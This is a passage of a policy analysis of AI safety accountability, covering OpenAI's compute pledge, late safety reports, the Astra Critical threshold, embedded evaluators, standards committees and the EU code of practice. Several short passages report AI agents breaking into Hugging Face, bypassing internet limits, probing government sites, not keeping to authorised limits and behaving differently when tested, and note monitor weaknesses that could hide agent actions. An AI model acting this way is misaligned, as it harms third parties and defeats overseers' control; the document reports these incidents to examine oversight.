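Ten months later, the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Unnamed people familiar with the team told Jeremy Kahn of Fortune, for his article *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI* (2024), that OpenAI had repeatedly refused the team's requests for computing power and that its share had never come close to 20%.

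OpenAI said that ending the team would integrate its work more deeply across the company's research. Sam Altman, the chief executive, replied to Leike's criticism by agreeing that OpenAI had a lot more to do. The company does not seem to have published how much computing power the team received.

Even this promise was hard to check. Kahn reported that staff did not know whether OpenAI meant to provide the computing power evenly over the four years or mostly at the end. If OpenAI planned to provide most of it in the fourth year, it had not yet fallen behind when it dissolved the team that was supposed to receive it. The promise would also have become less of a burden over time, since a fifth of OpenAI's 2023 capacity would have been 2.5% of the total by 2026 if its capacity had doubled every year.

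### Models released before their safety reports

In the White House commitments, companies promised to publish reports covering safety tests but set no deadline. In the Seoul commitments, they promised to assess risks before deployment, but not to publish the assessments by then. Three releases in 2025 exposed the lack of a publication deadline.

| Model | What the company did | What the company or its adviser said |
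|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | Released it on 25 March and published a six-page safety document about three weeks later | The release was experimental, and the document would come with general availability |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | Released it in April without a safety report of its own | It was not a frontier model |
| xAI's Grok 4 | Released it in July and published a safety document in August | A safety adviser said that xAI had tested for dangerous capabilities |

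TechCrunch reported Google's explanation in *Google is shipping Gemini models faster than its AI safety reports* (2025) and OpenAI's in *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025). OpenAI's explanation fits the wording of the July 2023 promise, which covered only models more powerful than any already released. Google's is weaker because the company had presented Gemini 2.5 Pro as its most intelligent model, and the promise covered public releases without exempting experimental ones.

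TIME reported in August 2025 that 60 British parliamentarians had accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that outsiders, including the UK's AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute), had tested the model. That may be true, and a late report does not prove that a company skipped its tests. But until the report appears, people are using the model without being able to tell whether the company tested it.

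A company that publishes on time may still have finished its testing late. The institute's reviewers noted that OpenAI's outside testing was complete only after a period of broad use inside the company. OpenAI was the only company to disclose the timing of its outside testing relative to internal use, so the others may have done the same or worse.

### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical threshold

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework faced its hardest test so far in August 2026. The framework requires safeguards even during development for models at its top level, Critical. In cybersecurity, a model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human intervention, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attacks on well-defended targets given only a general goal.

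Early that month, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its next model, Astra, had reached the Critical level. Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026) that the company had paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its strengthened controls.

On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cited the evidence about Astra and an incident in July as reasons for slowing down. In that incident, the company's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security evaluation. OpenAI said Astra was not involved. According to Axios, in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company had paused for two weeks some of the training that prepares its latest models for release. It also delayed its largest planned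 frontier training run of this kind until 28 August.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, confirmed that Astra was the first model the company had placed at the Critical level. The release began two days later, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) appeared the same day. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) lists stricter isolation and encryption of saved copies of the model among the new protections. OpenAI also restricted access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported the company's warning that the safeguards might interrupt legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security.

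As far as outsiders can tell, OpenAI followed its framework. It gave its model the most serious rating, which a company has commercial reasons to avoid, and it accepted delays and some annoyance for its customers. But the framework's protection during development depends on OpenAI noticing the danger early, and OpenAI first raised the possibility less than four weeks before release, when much of the training was probably over. OpenAI also judged for itself whether the safeguards were sufficient. Its leaders can override the internal group that advises them on this, and the institute recommended removing that power.

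The 2023 version of the framework would have allowed the release only if the safeguards had brought Astra's risk rating down two levels, to medium.

OpenAI stopped work again in September. The Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) that on 20 September an agent in a training run got around limits on its internet access. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other training of its most capable models, as well as testing and use that gave them access to tools. It said it would resume training only once it was confident in additional safeguards. The Associated Press, in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, instead linked the pause to incidents during the summer.

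Later that month, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the company had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. The framework's thresholds cover dangerous capabilities, not whether a model obeys limits, so OpenAI seems to have done more than the thresholds required. Yet by 19 November it had released GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Zvi's weekly newsletter, *AI #195*. OpenAI alone had decided when its models were safe enough to resume releases.

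### Why outsiders can rarely check

Publishing more information would solve only part of the problem. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) uses the political scientist Mark Bovens's three conditions for accountability: outsiders must be able to see what someone does, a competent body must be able to demand an explanation, and that body must be able to impose consequences. A company that publishes a safety report meets part of the first condition. Under the voluntary promises, nobody could make OpenAI explain its 20% or penalise Google for a late document.

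Outsiders also cannot see many of the relevant facts, such as how a company divides its computing power, what its agents do internally or when a training run resumes. OpenAI recently published a measure of how well its base models predict text over time and, according to Zvi's *AI #197*, suggested that it could help people follow the pace of development. The measure is useful, but outsiders still depend on OpenAI to calculate it honestly.

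Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because it arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on a company's monitoring and procedures, which testers can't examine through the model alone. Rost adds that recent models can detect when they are being tested and change their behaviour, so even full access to a model's weights and training records may not reveal how it will behave in use.

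CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that companies worry outside evaluators could pass their secrets to competitors, which gives them a reason to limit evaluators' access. Courts may force more disclosure than voluntary arrangements do. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and that its attorney general described the Hugging Face incident as one of 80 that showed a "loss of control". These are allegations that OpenAI will have to answer in court.

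### Embedded evaluators and compliance reviews

Embedded evaluators are outside researchers who work inside a company and can see some of what its staff see. After Anthropic promised to admit them in September 2026, Altman promised that OpenAI would give independent evaluators "employee-like access".

OpenAI had already tried a smaller version. For three weeks that summer, METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, each sent one researcher to examine the system that monitors OpenAI's AI agents. The researchers found several weaknesses, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its live safeguards, though they had not verified the fixes. Their findings are a good argument for sending more people for longer.

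On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four groups: Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire and Transluce. Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests.

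Apollo's terms are the easiest to compare with those of the summer pilot. They come from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and from passages Zvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| | METR and Redwood, summer 2026 | Apollo Research, from November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| People and time | Two people for three weeks | Six people for four months |
| Access | Internal code, documentation and some technical staff | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and researchers |
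| Public report | A broad summary of a 61-page report | Two reports giving methods, conclusions and limitations |
| Redactions | OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not independently disclose that it had | OpenAI may redact confidential information, but not simply because it is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain the effect |
| Conversations with staff | Publication terms unknown | Apollo may publish what it learns only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |

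The new terms are clearly better, but they fall short of what Altman promised. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who objected that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This is a serious limit because someone with worrying information may not want the company to know who shared it.

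OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that evaluators can ask to speak to people who are not on the list. It also said the programme supports its commitments under the White House accord, which calls for independent assessment. The accord is easier to meet than Altman's promise, so OpenAI could truthfully report meeting it without having kept the promise. Zvi thinks OpenAI may well have met the accord, but he worries that it was retreating from Altman's promise by not mentioning it.

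Independent compliance reviewers would check a company's records against each clause of its framework. A reviewer with access to OpenAI's computing records could have found out how much computing power the Superalignment team received. Dated test results would have shown whether Google finished its safety tests before it released Gemini 2.5 Pro, and internal logs could show when Astra's extra safeguards started working.

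Independent reviews are still rare. Anthropic has committed to them, but one of the institute's reviewers found that it had "no independent audit" of its safety evaluations. The institute also noted that Google DeepMind and OpenAI offer to pay their outside testers, which limits the testers' independence. An audit required by law would not depend on the company's invitation, but reviewers would still need a text precise enough to check. Amazon's promise to apply "appropriate safeguards", for example, gives them little to compare with the company's records.

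## How standards committees turn safety goals into technical requirements

Standards committees aim to write requirements specific enough for an outside reviewer to check. Two committees do most of this work for AI. The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission jointly run SC 42 (ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42), which writes international standards. CEN and CENELEC set up JTC 21 in June 2021 to write European standards, including harmonised standards for the EU's AI Act. In July 2026, SC 42 had 44 published standards and 48 in development, while JTC 21 had 18 published and 35 in development, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a Luxembourg government data sheet.

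Most standards are voluntary, although policymakers can make one binding by referring to it in a regulation. Harmonised standards are also voluntary. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the legal presumption attached to them starts only after the Commission has reviewed the published standard and listed it in the EU's Official Journal.

### From proposal to review

A European standard normally goes through six stages:

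1. Proposal. Members decide whether to start a project and what it should cover. The proposal for a standard on AI risk management, which BSI, the British member, posted on its website, promised requirements that would "mirror at least Article 9" of the AI Act. Work began on 9 April 2024, according to DIN's *AI Risk Management*, the German member's project page.
2. Working draft. A group of experts writes the text. An editor collects their comments and proposes an answer to each, and anyone who is dissatisfied can ask the group to reconsider.
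3. Enquiry. The draft goes to every national standards body, which gathers comments from people in its country and votes.
4. Formal vote. The editor revises the text and the national bodies vote again.
5. Publication. The national bodies must adopt the standard without changing it.
6. Review. Committees typically revise a standard every five years, though they can do so sooner.

SC 42 follows a similar path under different names. Between votes, both committees work by consensus, which ISO and IEC define as general agreement without sustained opposition from any important interest on a substantial issue. Unanimity isn't required, but a persistent minority can slow a text down considerably, and the easiest way to end its opposition is often to make the wording more general.

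National bodies sometimes reject a draft. In January 2026, an enquiry closed on JTC 21's standard for quality management, the procedures a company uses to make sure it complies with the AI Act. The European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), produced for JTC 21, reports that the draft failed on both required counts: the number of members in favour and the share of the population they represented. The draft also drew 1,288 comments. The working group scheduled a five-day meeting in London in March to go through the disputed comments, and JTC 21 had published the standard by July.

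Bowen's point that people who hear "no" can ask again applies here. It is unclear whether the committee improved the text or only made it easier to accept. Anyone can buy both versions and compare them, but under CEN-CENELEC's rules, working documents, including comments, stay inside the organisation.

### Who sits, who votes and who pays

Countries are the members of both committees. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (Fort, 2024) describes ISO and IEC as private institutions in which national delegations have equal votes. CEN-CENELEC has 34 national members and counts their votes both equally and weighted by population. The experts who write the drafts take part through their national bodies.

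Seven European Commission officials follow JTC 21 as observers and may advise but not vote or draft. EU law also lets four organisations representing small businesses, consumers, environmental groups and workers join the discussions and submit opinions, but they cannot vote either. At a CEN-CENELEC event in January 2026, ETUC (2026), which represents workers, said its right to give an opinion had "limited teeth". To influence the votes, it would have to persuade the 34 national bodies one by one, and it said it does not have 34 experts to do this.

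National bodies can be hard to approach. In the High-Level Forum on Standardisation's *Annexes survey results* (2024), eight of the fourteen member states that replied had no contact person for small firms, civil society or academics who wanted to take part.

Employers usually pay for their experts' time and travel, which favours organisations that can spare someone for years. The EU gives the four organisations grants, averaging €1.37 million a year for the consumer group ANEC and €366,000 for ETUC, but the grants have to cover standards on every subject, not only AI. In a February 2026 reply to the EU's Ombudsman, the European Commission said that EU funding mostly offsets what these groups spend on taking part, but it also listed the cost of participation among their main remaining difficulties.

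The best evidence on JTC 21's composition is a survey the committee ran in spring 2025, which 146 of 195 eligible participants answered. The Commission reports that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of respondents. If the majority was narrow and none of the 49 non-respondents belonged to these groups, their share of all eligible participants could be as low as 38%. The "independents" may also include consultants who work for technology companies. Outsiders cannot check participants' affiliations because the committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert, and the code of conduct tells participants not to reveal one another's affiliations.

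There seem to be no public figures on how often either committee's delegates change. A country keeps its vote when its expert leaves, and the drafts and recorded answers to comments help a successor catch up. But experience is hard to replace. When CEN-CENELEC needed to speed up JTC 21's work in 2025, it turned to experts who were already active.

### Risk management in three documents

Both committees have worked on risk management, and each has left companies to decide how much risk is acceptable. In 2023, SC 42 published ISO/IEC 23894, which gives guidance on applying ISO 31000, the general risk management standard, to AI. ISO/IEC 23894 contains only recommendations, so a company cannot be certified against it.

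ISO/IEC 42001, published later the same year, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and reviews through which an organisation runs its work on AI. The organisation must set its own risk criteria, assess risks against them, deal with those that are too high, assess how its systems affect people and society, and keep improving the process. Certifiers can audit all of this, and SC 42 has written a separate standard for them. A certificate is good evidence that a company has a process and follows it, but much weaker evidence that any particular product is safe.

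The Commission considered using ISO/IEC 42001 as the quality-management standard for the AI Act but ruled it unsuitable, citing basic differences in the concept of risk and the purpose of the management system. ISO 31000 defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, normally the organisation's own, whereas the AI Act is concerned with harm to other people. If a bank's software wrongly refuses loans to a few hundred people and none of them complains, the bank may face little risk even though it has harmed them. JTC 21 therefore wrote its own quality-management standard. It has also considered adopting ISO/IEC 42001 as a European standard, but without a legal presumption of conformity with the Act.

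CEN-CENELEC's European draft, *AI Risk Management* (2026), covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, but not risks faced by organisations. It defines risk by the probability and severity of harm. Under the draft, a provider, the company that puts an AI system on the market, must identify hazards, estimate and evaluate the risks, reduce them, test the system, and judge the risk that remains. The provider must also keep records and continue monitoring after the sale.

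The draft "does not specify acceptable risk levels" and instead requires providers to set their own objective criteria for acceptability. Suppose two companies sell similar software that ranks job applicants, and both find that it marks down people who have taken career breaks, most of whom are women. Under its own criteria, one company might judge the remaining difference unacceptable while the other allows it. Both could follow the standard if they could justify their criteria. The annexes on evidence and fundamental rights might narrow the gap, but they are "informative", which in standards means not binding.

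Article 9 requires that the remaining risk be "judged to be acceptable" but does not define how much risk is acceptable, so the committee had no clear limit to remove. Legislators left the detail to the standard, and the standard leaves it to the provider, much as the Seoul text let each developer set its own thresholds. Unlike the Seoul text, the European draft adds records, test plans and reviews that an inspector could ask to see.

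There are good reasons for this approach. No single number could suit both exam-marking software and a medical device, and the draft's sentence on risk levels closely follows ISO 14971, the risk-management standard for medical devices. But device makers can draw on clinical trials and decades of injury reports when they set their criteria, and few AI providers have comparable evidence.

The Commission may still object to the risk-management draft, which has whole sections on management responsibilities and staff competence. The Commission's checklist for reviewing harmonised standards calls for reproducible tests, no room for arbitrary choices, and requirements on a product's properties instead of a company's competence or resources. But the Act itself requires a risk management system, so the Commission can hardly reject a standard for describing one.

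### The European delay

The Commission requested the standards in May 2023, more than a year before the AI Act came into force. Euronews (2025) reported that they had been due by August 2025 but that CEN-CENELEC expected them in 2026. Some drafts were far behind schedule. The draft on logging, the automatic recording of what a system does, was due to go out for enquiry on 12 February 2025 but went out on 28 May 2026, according to the page for CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026).

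In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC adopted what they called exceptional measures to have the standards ready by the end of 2026. Their *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes two shortcuts. A small group would finish six of the most delayed drafts before the working groups commented on them, and a draft that passed its enquiry could skip the formal vote.

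By July 2026, JTC 21 had published the quality-management standard, but its standards on risk management, logging, human oversight, bias and cybersecurity were still in development. The German version of the risk-management draft was open for public comment until 11 November 2026, according to DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026). JTC 21 took up to six months to publish the quality-management standard after the enquiry on it closed. At that pace, the risk-management standard would appear in spring 2027. This is consistent with CADE's *Commission prepares fallback guidelines amid delays to technical standards*, which reports that several standards are now expected only by April 2027.

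The EU then moved the legal deadline. The committees influenced this change, though their job was to work out how companies should comply. Most duties for high-risk systems were due to apply in August 2026. Under the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the Council of the EU approved in June 2026, they will apply from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, *Regulating AI Agents*, 2026). The earlier date is for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as in hiring or education, and the later one is for AI in products that already have their own safety rules.

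If the standards arrive in April 2027, the Commission will have about seven months to review and list them before the first date. It told the Ombudsman that it did not plan to write its own binding specifications but could issue guidance to fill the gaps. CADE reports that the Commission is now drafting such guidance, which should help companies but would not give them a legal presumption of compliance.

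### Why the standards are late

Much of the delay comes from the amount and novelty of the work. Adam Leon Smith, a standards specialist who chairs the AIQI Consortium, points out that parts of the AI Act have no counterpart in existing international work. The documents also depend on one another. The risk-management draft of May 2026 incorporates another draft covering logging, transparency and human oversight. But the version of that other draft that CEN sent out the same month covered only logging, because JTC 21 had split the subjects into separate parts. Someone will have to correct the reference and check whether the risk-management text still works.

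JTC 21 also has few people for so much drafting. It has 195 participants and 35 documents in development, an average of fewer than six people per document if nobody works on more than one. CEN-CENELEC's decision to create a drafting group suggests that it was short of writers rather than commenters.

Disagreements among committee members added to these problems. The JRC, the Commission's research centre, found in 2024 that members often struggled to agree on which projects to start and what they should cover. Smith later described heated debates among the experts over working methods, participation rules and governance. These disputes arose partly because the work was new, and a committee writing its first standard on fundamental rights has more to argue about than one updating a standard for lifts.

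The evidence that lobbying caused the delay is much weaker. Companies have mixed interests because late standards leave them unsure how to comply but also strengthen the case for postponing the duties. Some governments wanted to freeze parts of the Act because the standards were not ready. Lobbying may have helped turn the delay into a change in the law, but that doesn't show that lobbyists slowed the committee.

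The shortcuts are meant to save time but could weaken the standards. According to the law firm CMS, several committee members have warned that the measures could undermine consensus. If a draft passes its enquiry and skips the formal vote, JTC 21 will deal with the comments in the next version of the standard. The current version could then be published with a flaw that a consumer group had correctly identified, and following it would still carry a presumption of compliance if the Commission accepts it.

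### Whether companies have too much influence

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025 that a few large companies dominate AI standard-setting. It wants the Commission to publish experts' affiliations, make consultants disclose their clients, and release minutes and working documents. The Ombudsman opened an inquiry that September, and it was still open in May 2026.

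The Commission replied that turning legal requirements into technical specifications takes industry expertise, and that companies are the main users of the results. CEN-CENELEC claims that JTC 21 has attracted the widest participation ever in European AI standardisation. Some evidence supports this defence. The group representing small businesses chairs the working group on risk management and quality management, and ANEC has experts in every working group. The procedure also produces a text that 34 countries must adopt unchanged, which no company could achieve with its own framework.

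Industry engineers' technical expertise probably makes them the right people to decide what a system's logs should record. But according to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence*, standards committees also have to make broader discretionary choices about how to protect fundamental rights. An engineer can measure how often hiring software marks down women, but has no special authority to decide what rate is acceptable. If a committee leaves acceptable risk to providers, that decision passes to the companies whose products are in question.

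Most people also have to pay to read standards, because ISO and IEC rely on sales for part of their income. DIN charged at least €173.40 for the German risk-management draft. In 2024, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that there was an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards, because they form part of EU law. The Commission maintains that this applies only once it has listed a standard in the Official Journal. On that reading, the right of free access would begin after public comment on the text had closed.

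### Why frontier models fit badly

The standards the Commission requested cover high-risk systems, which the AI Act defines largely by their use. The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, so these standards were not designed to cover the tests for weapons and cyberattacks that companies promised in Seoul.

The same approach would be hard to apply to frontier models. Under the European risk-management draft, a provider starts from the system's intended purpose and foreseeable misuse, but a frontier model has thousands of purposes. The draft also treats the state of the art as generally accepted good practice, which need not include research "still in an experimental stage". Most tests for dangerous capabilities are still experimental, and a test can stop being informative within a year or two, as Anthropic found with biology.

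Standards committees also work much more slowly than developers. Between April 2024, when the European risk-management project began, and July 2026, Anthropic issued eight versions of its framework, while JTC 21 produced one draft for enquiry. A five-year review cycle could leave auditors checking for dangers that newer models had made obsolete. But faster revision isn't always better, since some of those eight versions loosened Anthropic's promises, and a company cannot rewrite a standard on its own.

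Fort points out that SC 42 is also limited because its parent bodies, ISO and IEC, respond to members' proposals, which reflect market demand, rather than setting their own agenda. Demand is high for common terminology and certificates but low for agreement on when to stop training a model. She suggests that government AI safety institutes could develop standards through three groups of countries, and rates each group.

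| Group | Responsiveness | Legitimacy | Expertise | Example of a suitable standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The ten countries and the EU that signed the Seoul Declaration | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for frontier models |
| The United States and China, possibly with the Seoul signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
| A broad membership like SC 42's | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for interpreting models |

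The ratings are Fort's judgements, not measurements, but they illustrate a difficulty. Expertise in frontier models is concentrated in a few countries, and a standard written by those countries alone would have less authority in others.

Government institutes already help turn safety goals into technical requirements. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) found that the British, American and Japanese institutes all treated standards as one of their main functions, along with research and cooperation. Their work centred on testing advanced models, and none had regulatory powers. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which housed the American institute, published a guide to managing the risks of generative AI in July 2024. Developers also contribute through their own frameworks and the Frontier Model Forum's technical reports.

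The institutes' guidance comes out faster than standards and draws on people who have tested the models. It also lacks most of the requirements that slow standards down, which include national votes, a duty to answer comments, and a text that dozens of countries must adopt. Araujo and colleagues report criticism that the institutes duplicate the work of standards bodies and are close enough to industry to risk their impartiality. Companies can adopt as much or as little of the guidance as they like without legal consequence. For general-purpose models, the EU chose a code of practice, which providers can rely on until a harmonised standard exists.

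## How the European code of practice was drafted, signed and put into force

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice covers the years between the start of companies' legal duties for general-purpose AI models and the arrival of harmonised standards. The duties began on 2 August 2025, but Farrell and Emborg (2025), in a guide for the Future of Life Institute's AI Act website, expected the first standards in August 2027 or later. The code is also the fullest public record of people rewriting an AI safety commitment. Its drafters published three drafts before the final version of July 2025, and they explained many of their changes in the draft of December 2024.

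### What signing changes

Companies must meet the duties in the AI Act whether or not they sign the code. Under Article 53, every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model, summarise its training data and have a copyright policy. Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with "systemic risk", meaning large-scale risks specific to the most capable models. These providers must evaluate their models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The law presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, although a provider can contest this. Farrell and Emborg cited an estimate of 11 such providers worldwide in August 2025.

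Article 56 makes the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees these models, responsible for getting codes of practice written. A company that signs can use the code to show that it is meeting its duties. The European Commission (2025) told providers that, for signatories, it would focus its enforcement on whether they followed the code. A company that doesn't sign must prove compliance by other means and can expect more requests for information. According to Farrell and Emborg, the Commission may also reduce a signatory's fine in light of its commitments.

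Gardhouse and fellow legal scholars call this protection a presumption of conformity, but the chairs wrote in all three drafts that following the code was not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. The Act uses the word "presumption" for harmonised standards. The Commission could therefore, in principle, find that a company had followed the code and still broken the law.

### Who wrote the code

The AI Office chose thirteen chairs and vice-chairs for their expertise and lack of financial interest in the outcome. They worked unpaid, with support from a group of consultancies. They divided the work among four groups, covering transparency and copyright, systemic risk assessment, technical measures against those risks, and companies' internal governance. Yoshua Bengio, who had said that regulation needed to accompany the Seoul pledge, chaired the group on technical measures. Markus Anderljung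 of GovAI was a vice-chair of the governance group, and Alexander Zacherl, a vice-chair of the risk assessment group, had worked at DeepMind and the UK's AI Safety Institute.

Nearly a thousand people attended the opening meeting online on 30 September 2024. Over 1,000 stakeholders contributed, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). Each organisation could send one representative to each working group. Participants could comment but not vote, and the chairs decided what to write.

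Unlike the members of JTC 21, participants could not block the text. But the chairs needed companies to sign it, which gave the few providers of the most advanced models leverage that the other participants lacked.

The law also gave providers a special role in drafting. MediaLaws' *The GPAI Code of Practice, a long journey not over yet* quotes Article 56, which lets the AI Office invite providers to "participate in the drawing-up" of codes, while civil society, academics and others "may support the process". The chairs held separate workshops for providers in each drafting round. The European Audiovisual Observatory (2025) dates one of them to 23 October 2024, three weeks before the first draft appeared. Civil society organisations also had a separate workshop. CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* reported that all the major technology companies took part and saw participation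 as a way to shape the rules directly.

Participants had only two weeks to comment on the November draft, and the chairs published the December draft three weeks later, after receiving 354 survey responses. They warned readers that if a passage had not changed, "we simply may not have addressed these aspects yet". An unchanged passage in the December draft is therefore poor evidence that the chairs had considered and rejected objections to it.

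### Three provisions, four versions

The AI Act called for a finished code by 2 May 2025. The chairs published the final version on 10 July, ten weeks late. The table traces three provisions of the code's safety and security chapter, which applies only to models with systemic risk.

| | November 2024 | December 2024 | March 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluation before release | "Sufficient independent expert testing" | Required for a given risk under listed conditions, with room to justify exceptions | Required unless the model can be deemed sufficiently safe | Required, with two exemptions |
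| Listed systemic risks | Cyberattacks, CBRN weapons, loss of control, automated AI research, manipulation, discrimination | The same, with automated AI research placed under loss of human oversight | Cyberattacks, CBRN weapons, loss of control, manipulation | The same four, plus a required search for others |
| Serious incidents | Report to the AI Office | Report "without undue delay" and keep records for 12 months | Deadlines that depend on the harm | Deadlines of 2 to 15 days, and records kept for five years |

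#### Outside evaluation

The chairs proposed external testing in the European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024). The Decoder noted at the time that this went beyond the AI Act, which mentions such testing only in its preamble.

In the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), the chairs reported that some respondents wanted stricter requirements, while others wanted outside testing to be entirely voluntary. Providers argued that there were too few qualified evaluators, that the testing could be unnecessary and burdensome, and that it might become a requirement to get approval before releasing a model. Other participants continued to insist on mandatory testing.

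The chairs compromised with the providers. They added a decision tree showing when a company needed an outside assessment, and allowed a company to explain why it could not get one. They clarified that companies could disagree with an assessor's recommendations, and that the results were due only when the model went on sale. But they also promised assessors enough access, time and information, the ability to report their results independently, and protection from retaliation. These terms were better for evaluators than those OpenAI offered Apollo Research two years later, which let OpenAI redact confidential information.

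According to Wikipedia's article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the final version lets a company skip outside evaluation if its model is at least as safe as one that has already gone through the process, or if the company looked early for qualified evaluators and could not find any. The exemption for failed searches responds to the providers' point that evaluators are scarce, and it should matter less as more become available. The exemption for similar models could matter more over time. If outside evaluators test a model for biological risks and the company releases a successor six months later that it considers no more dangerous, much of the evidence for skipping a new evaluation would come from the company's own tests.

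Outside evaluation also depends on the quality of the tests. While the chairs were drafting the code, Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024) argued in *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* that results often depend on how questions are phrased and can vary between runs of the same test on the same model. They also criticised Meta for testing whether Llama 3 would refuse harmful requests without checking what happened after someone cheaply removed its safeguards. They proposed a permanent EU body of independent researchers to write and update evaluation standards. The final code requires rigorous testing, including tests of models combined with tools, but the chairs did not create such a body.

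#### The list of risks

The chairs had to decide which risks every signatory must assess. The list of these risks stayed in the code, although the AI Office had warned in a note in the December draft that it might belong in the Office's own guidelines, because "systemic risk" had to mean the same thing for companies that did not sign.

In December, the list of systemic risks included large-scale illegal discrimination, with the example of models that many organisations use to make important decisions about people. By March, the chairs had moved it to a set of further risks that companies could consider. The legal argument for the move was that the Act defines systemic risks as specific to the most advanced capabilities, and much weaker models can discriminate too. But the same definition includes negative effects on fundamental rights. Civil society groups and some members of the European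 Parliament objected to the change.

The objectors got part of what they wanted in July. Signatories must assess the four remaining risks, and Gardhouse and colleagues describe a second track that requires companies to identify other risks that meet the Act's criteria. A company therefore has to consider risks to fundamental rights, but it can still conclude that discrimination by its model isn't systemic. The Seoul commitments made a similar change to the White House promises by dropping societal harms such as bias from red-teaming.

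#### Serious incidents

The rules on incidents became stricter. Respondents supported the commitment to report serious incidents from the start and mainly asked the chairs to define a serious incident and explain how to report one. In December, the chairs told companies to concentrate on incidents that were easier to detect, such as deaths, damage to property and disruption of critical infrastructure. They left infringements of fundamental rights off the list, although the Act counts these as serious incidents. Companies were now only "encouraged" to report near misses.

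The final version gives a company two days to make an initial report if its model is involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harms, including infringements of fundamental rights. The Act already had similar deadlines for high-risk systems, which the chairs could follow. They also faced less opposition on reporting than on outside evaluation before release, because the Act requires companies to report serious incidents but does not clearly require outside evaluation.

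### What else the chairs cut

The December draft contained key performance indicators, suggested measures of whether a company was keeping its commitments. One was that outside assessors should get access to a released model within 30 days of asking. The chairs removed all the indicators in the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) and said they had sharpened the reporting commitments instead. An auditor could easily have checked the 30-day limit. Other indicators were less useful, such as a target that a company's framework should include written procedures for 100% of the commitments, which a company could meet with poor procedures.

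The November draft would have required companies to give the AI Office a safety report that matched the one they used for their own decisions. Some respondents said this would be burdensome and might lead legal departments to demand strict approval before staff could research a risk. The chairs accepted the argument and asked instead for the reasoning behind each decision. The worry about lawyers is plausible, but the AI Office lost a way to check that a company was telling regulators what it told its own executives.

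Providers also worried that sending the report before release would imply that they needed permission. The chairs made the report due at release, and the final code allows a delay of up to 15 business days if the company sends an interim report and the AI Office believes it is acting in good faith. Google published its safety document for Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks after releasing the model. A company could repeat that timing under the code, but the AI Office would already have an interim report.

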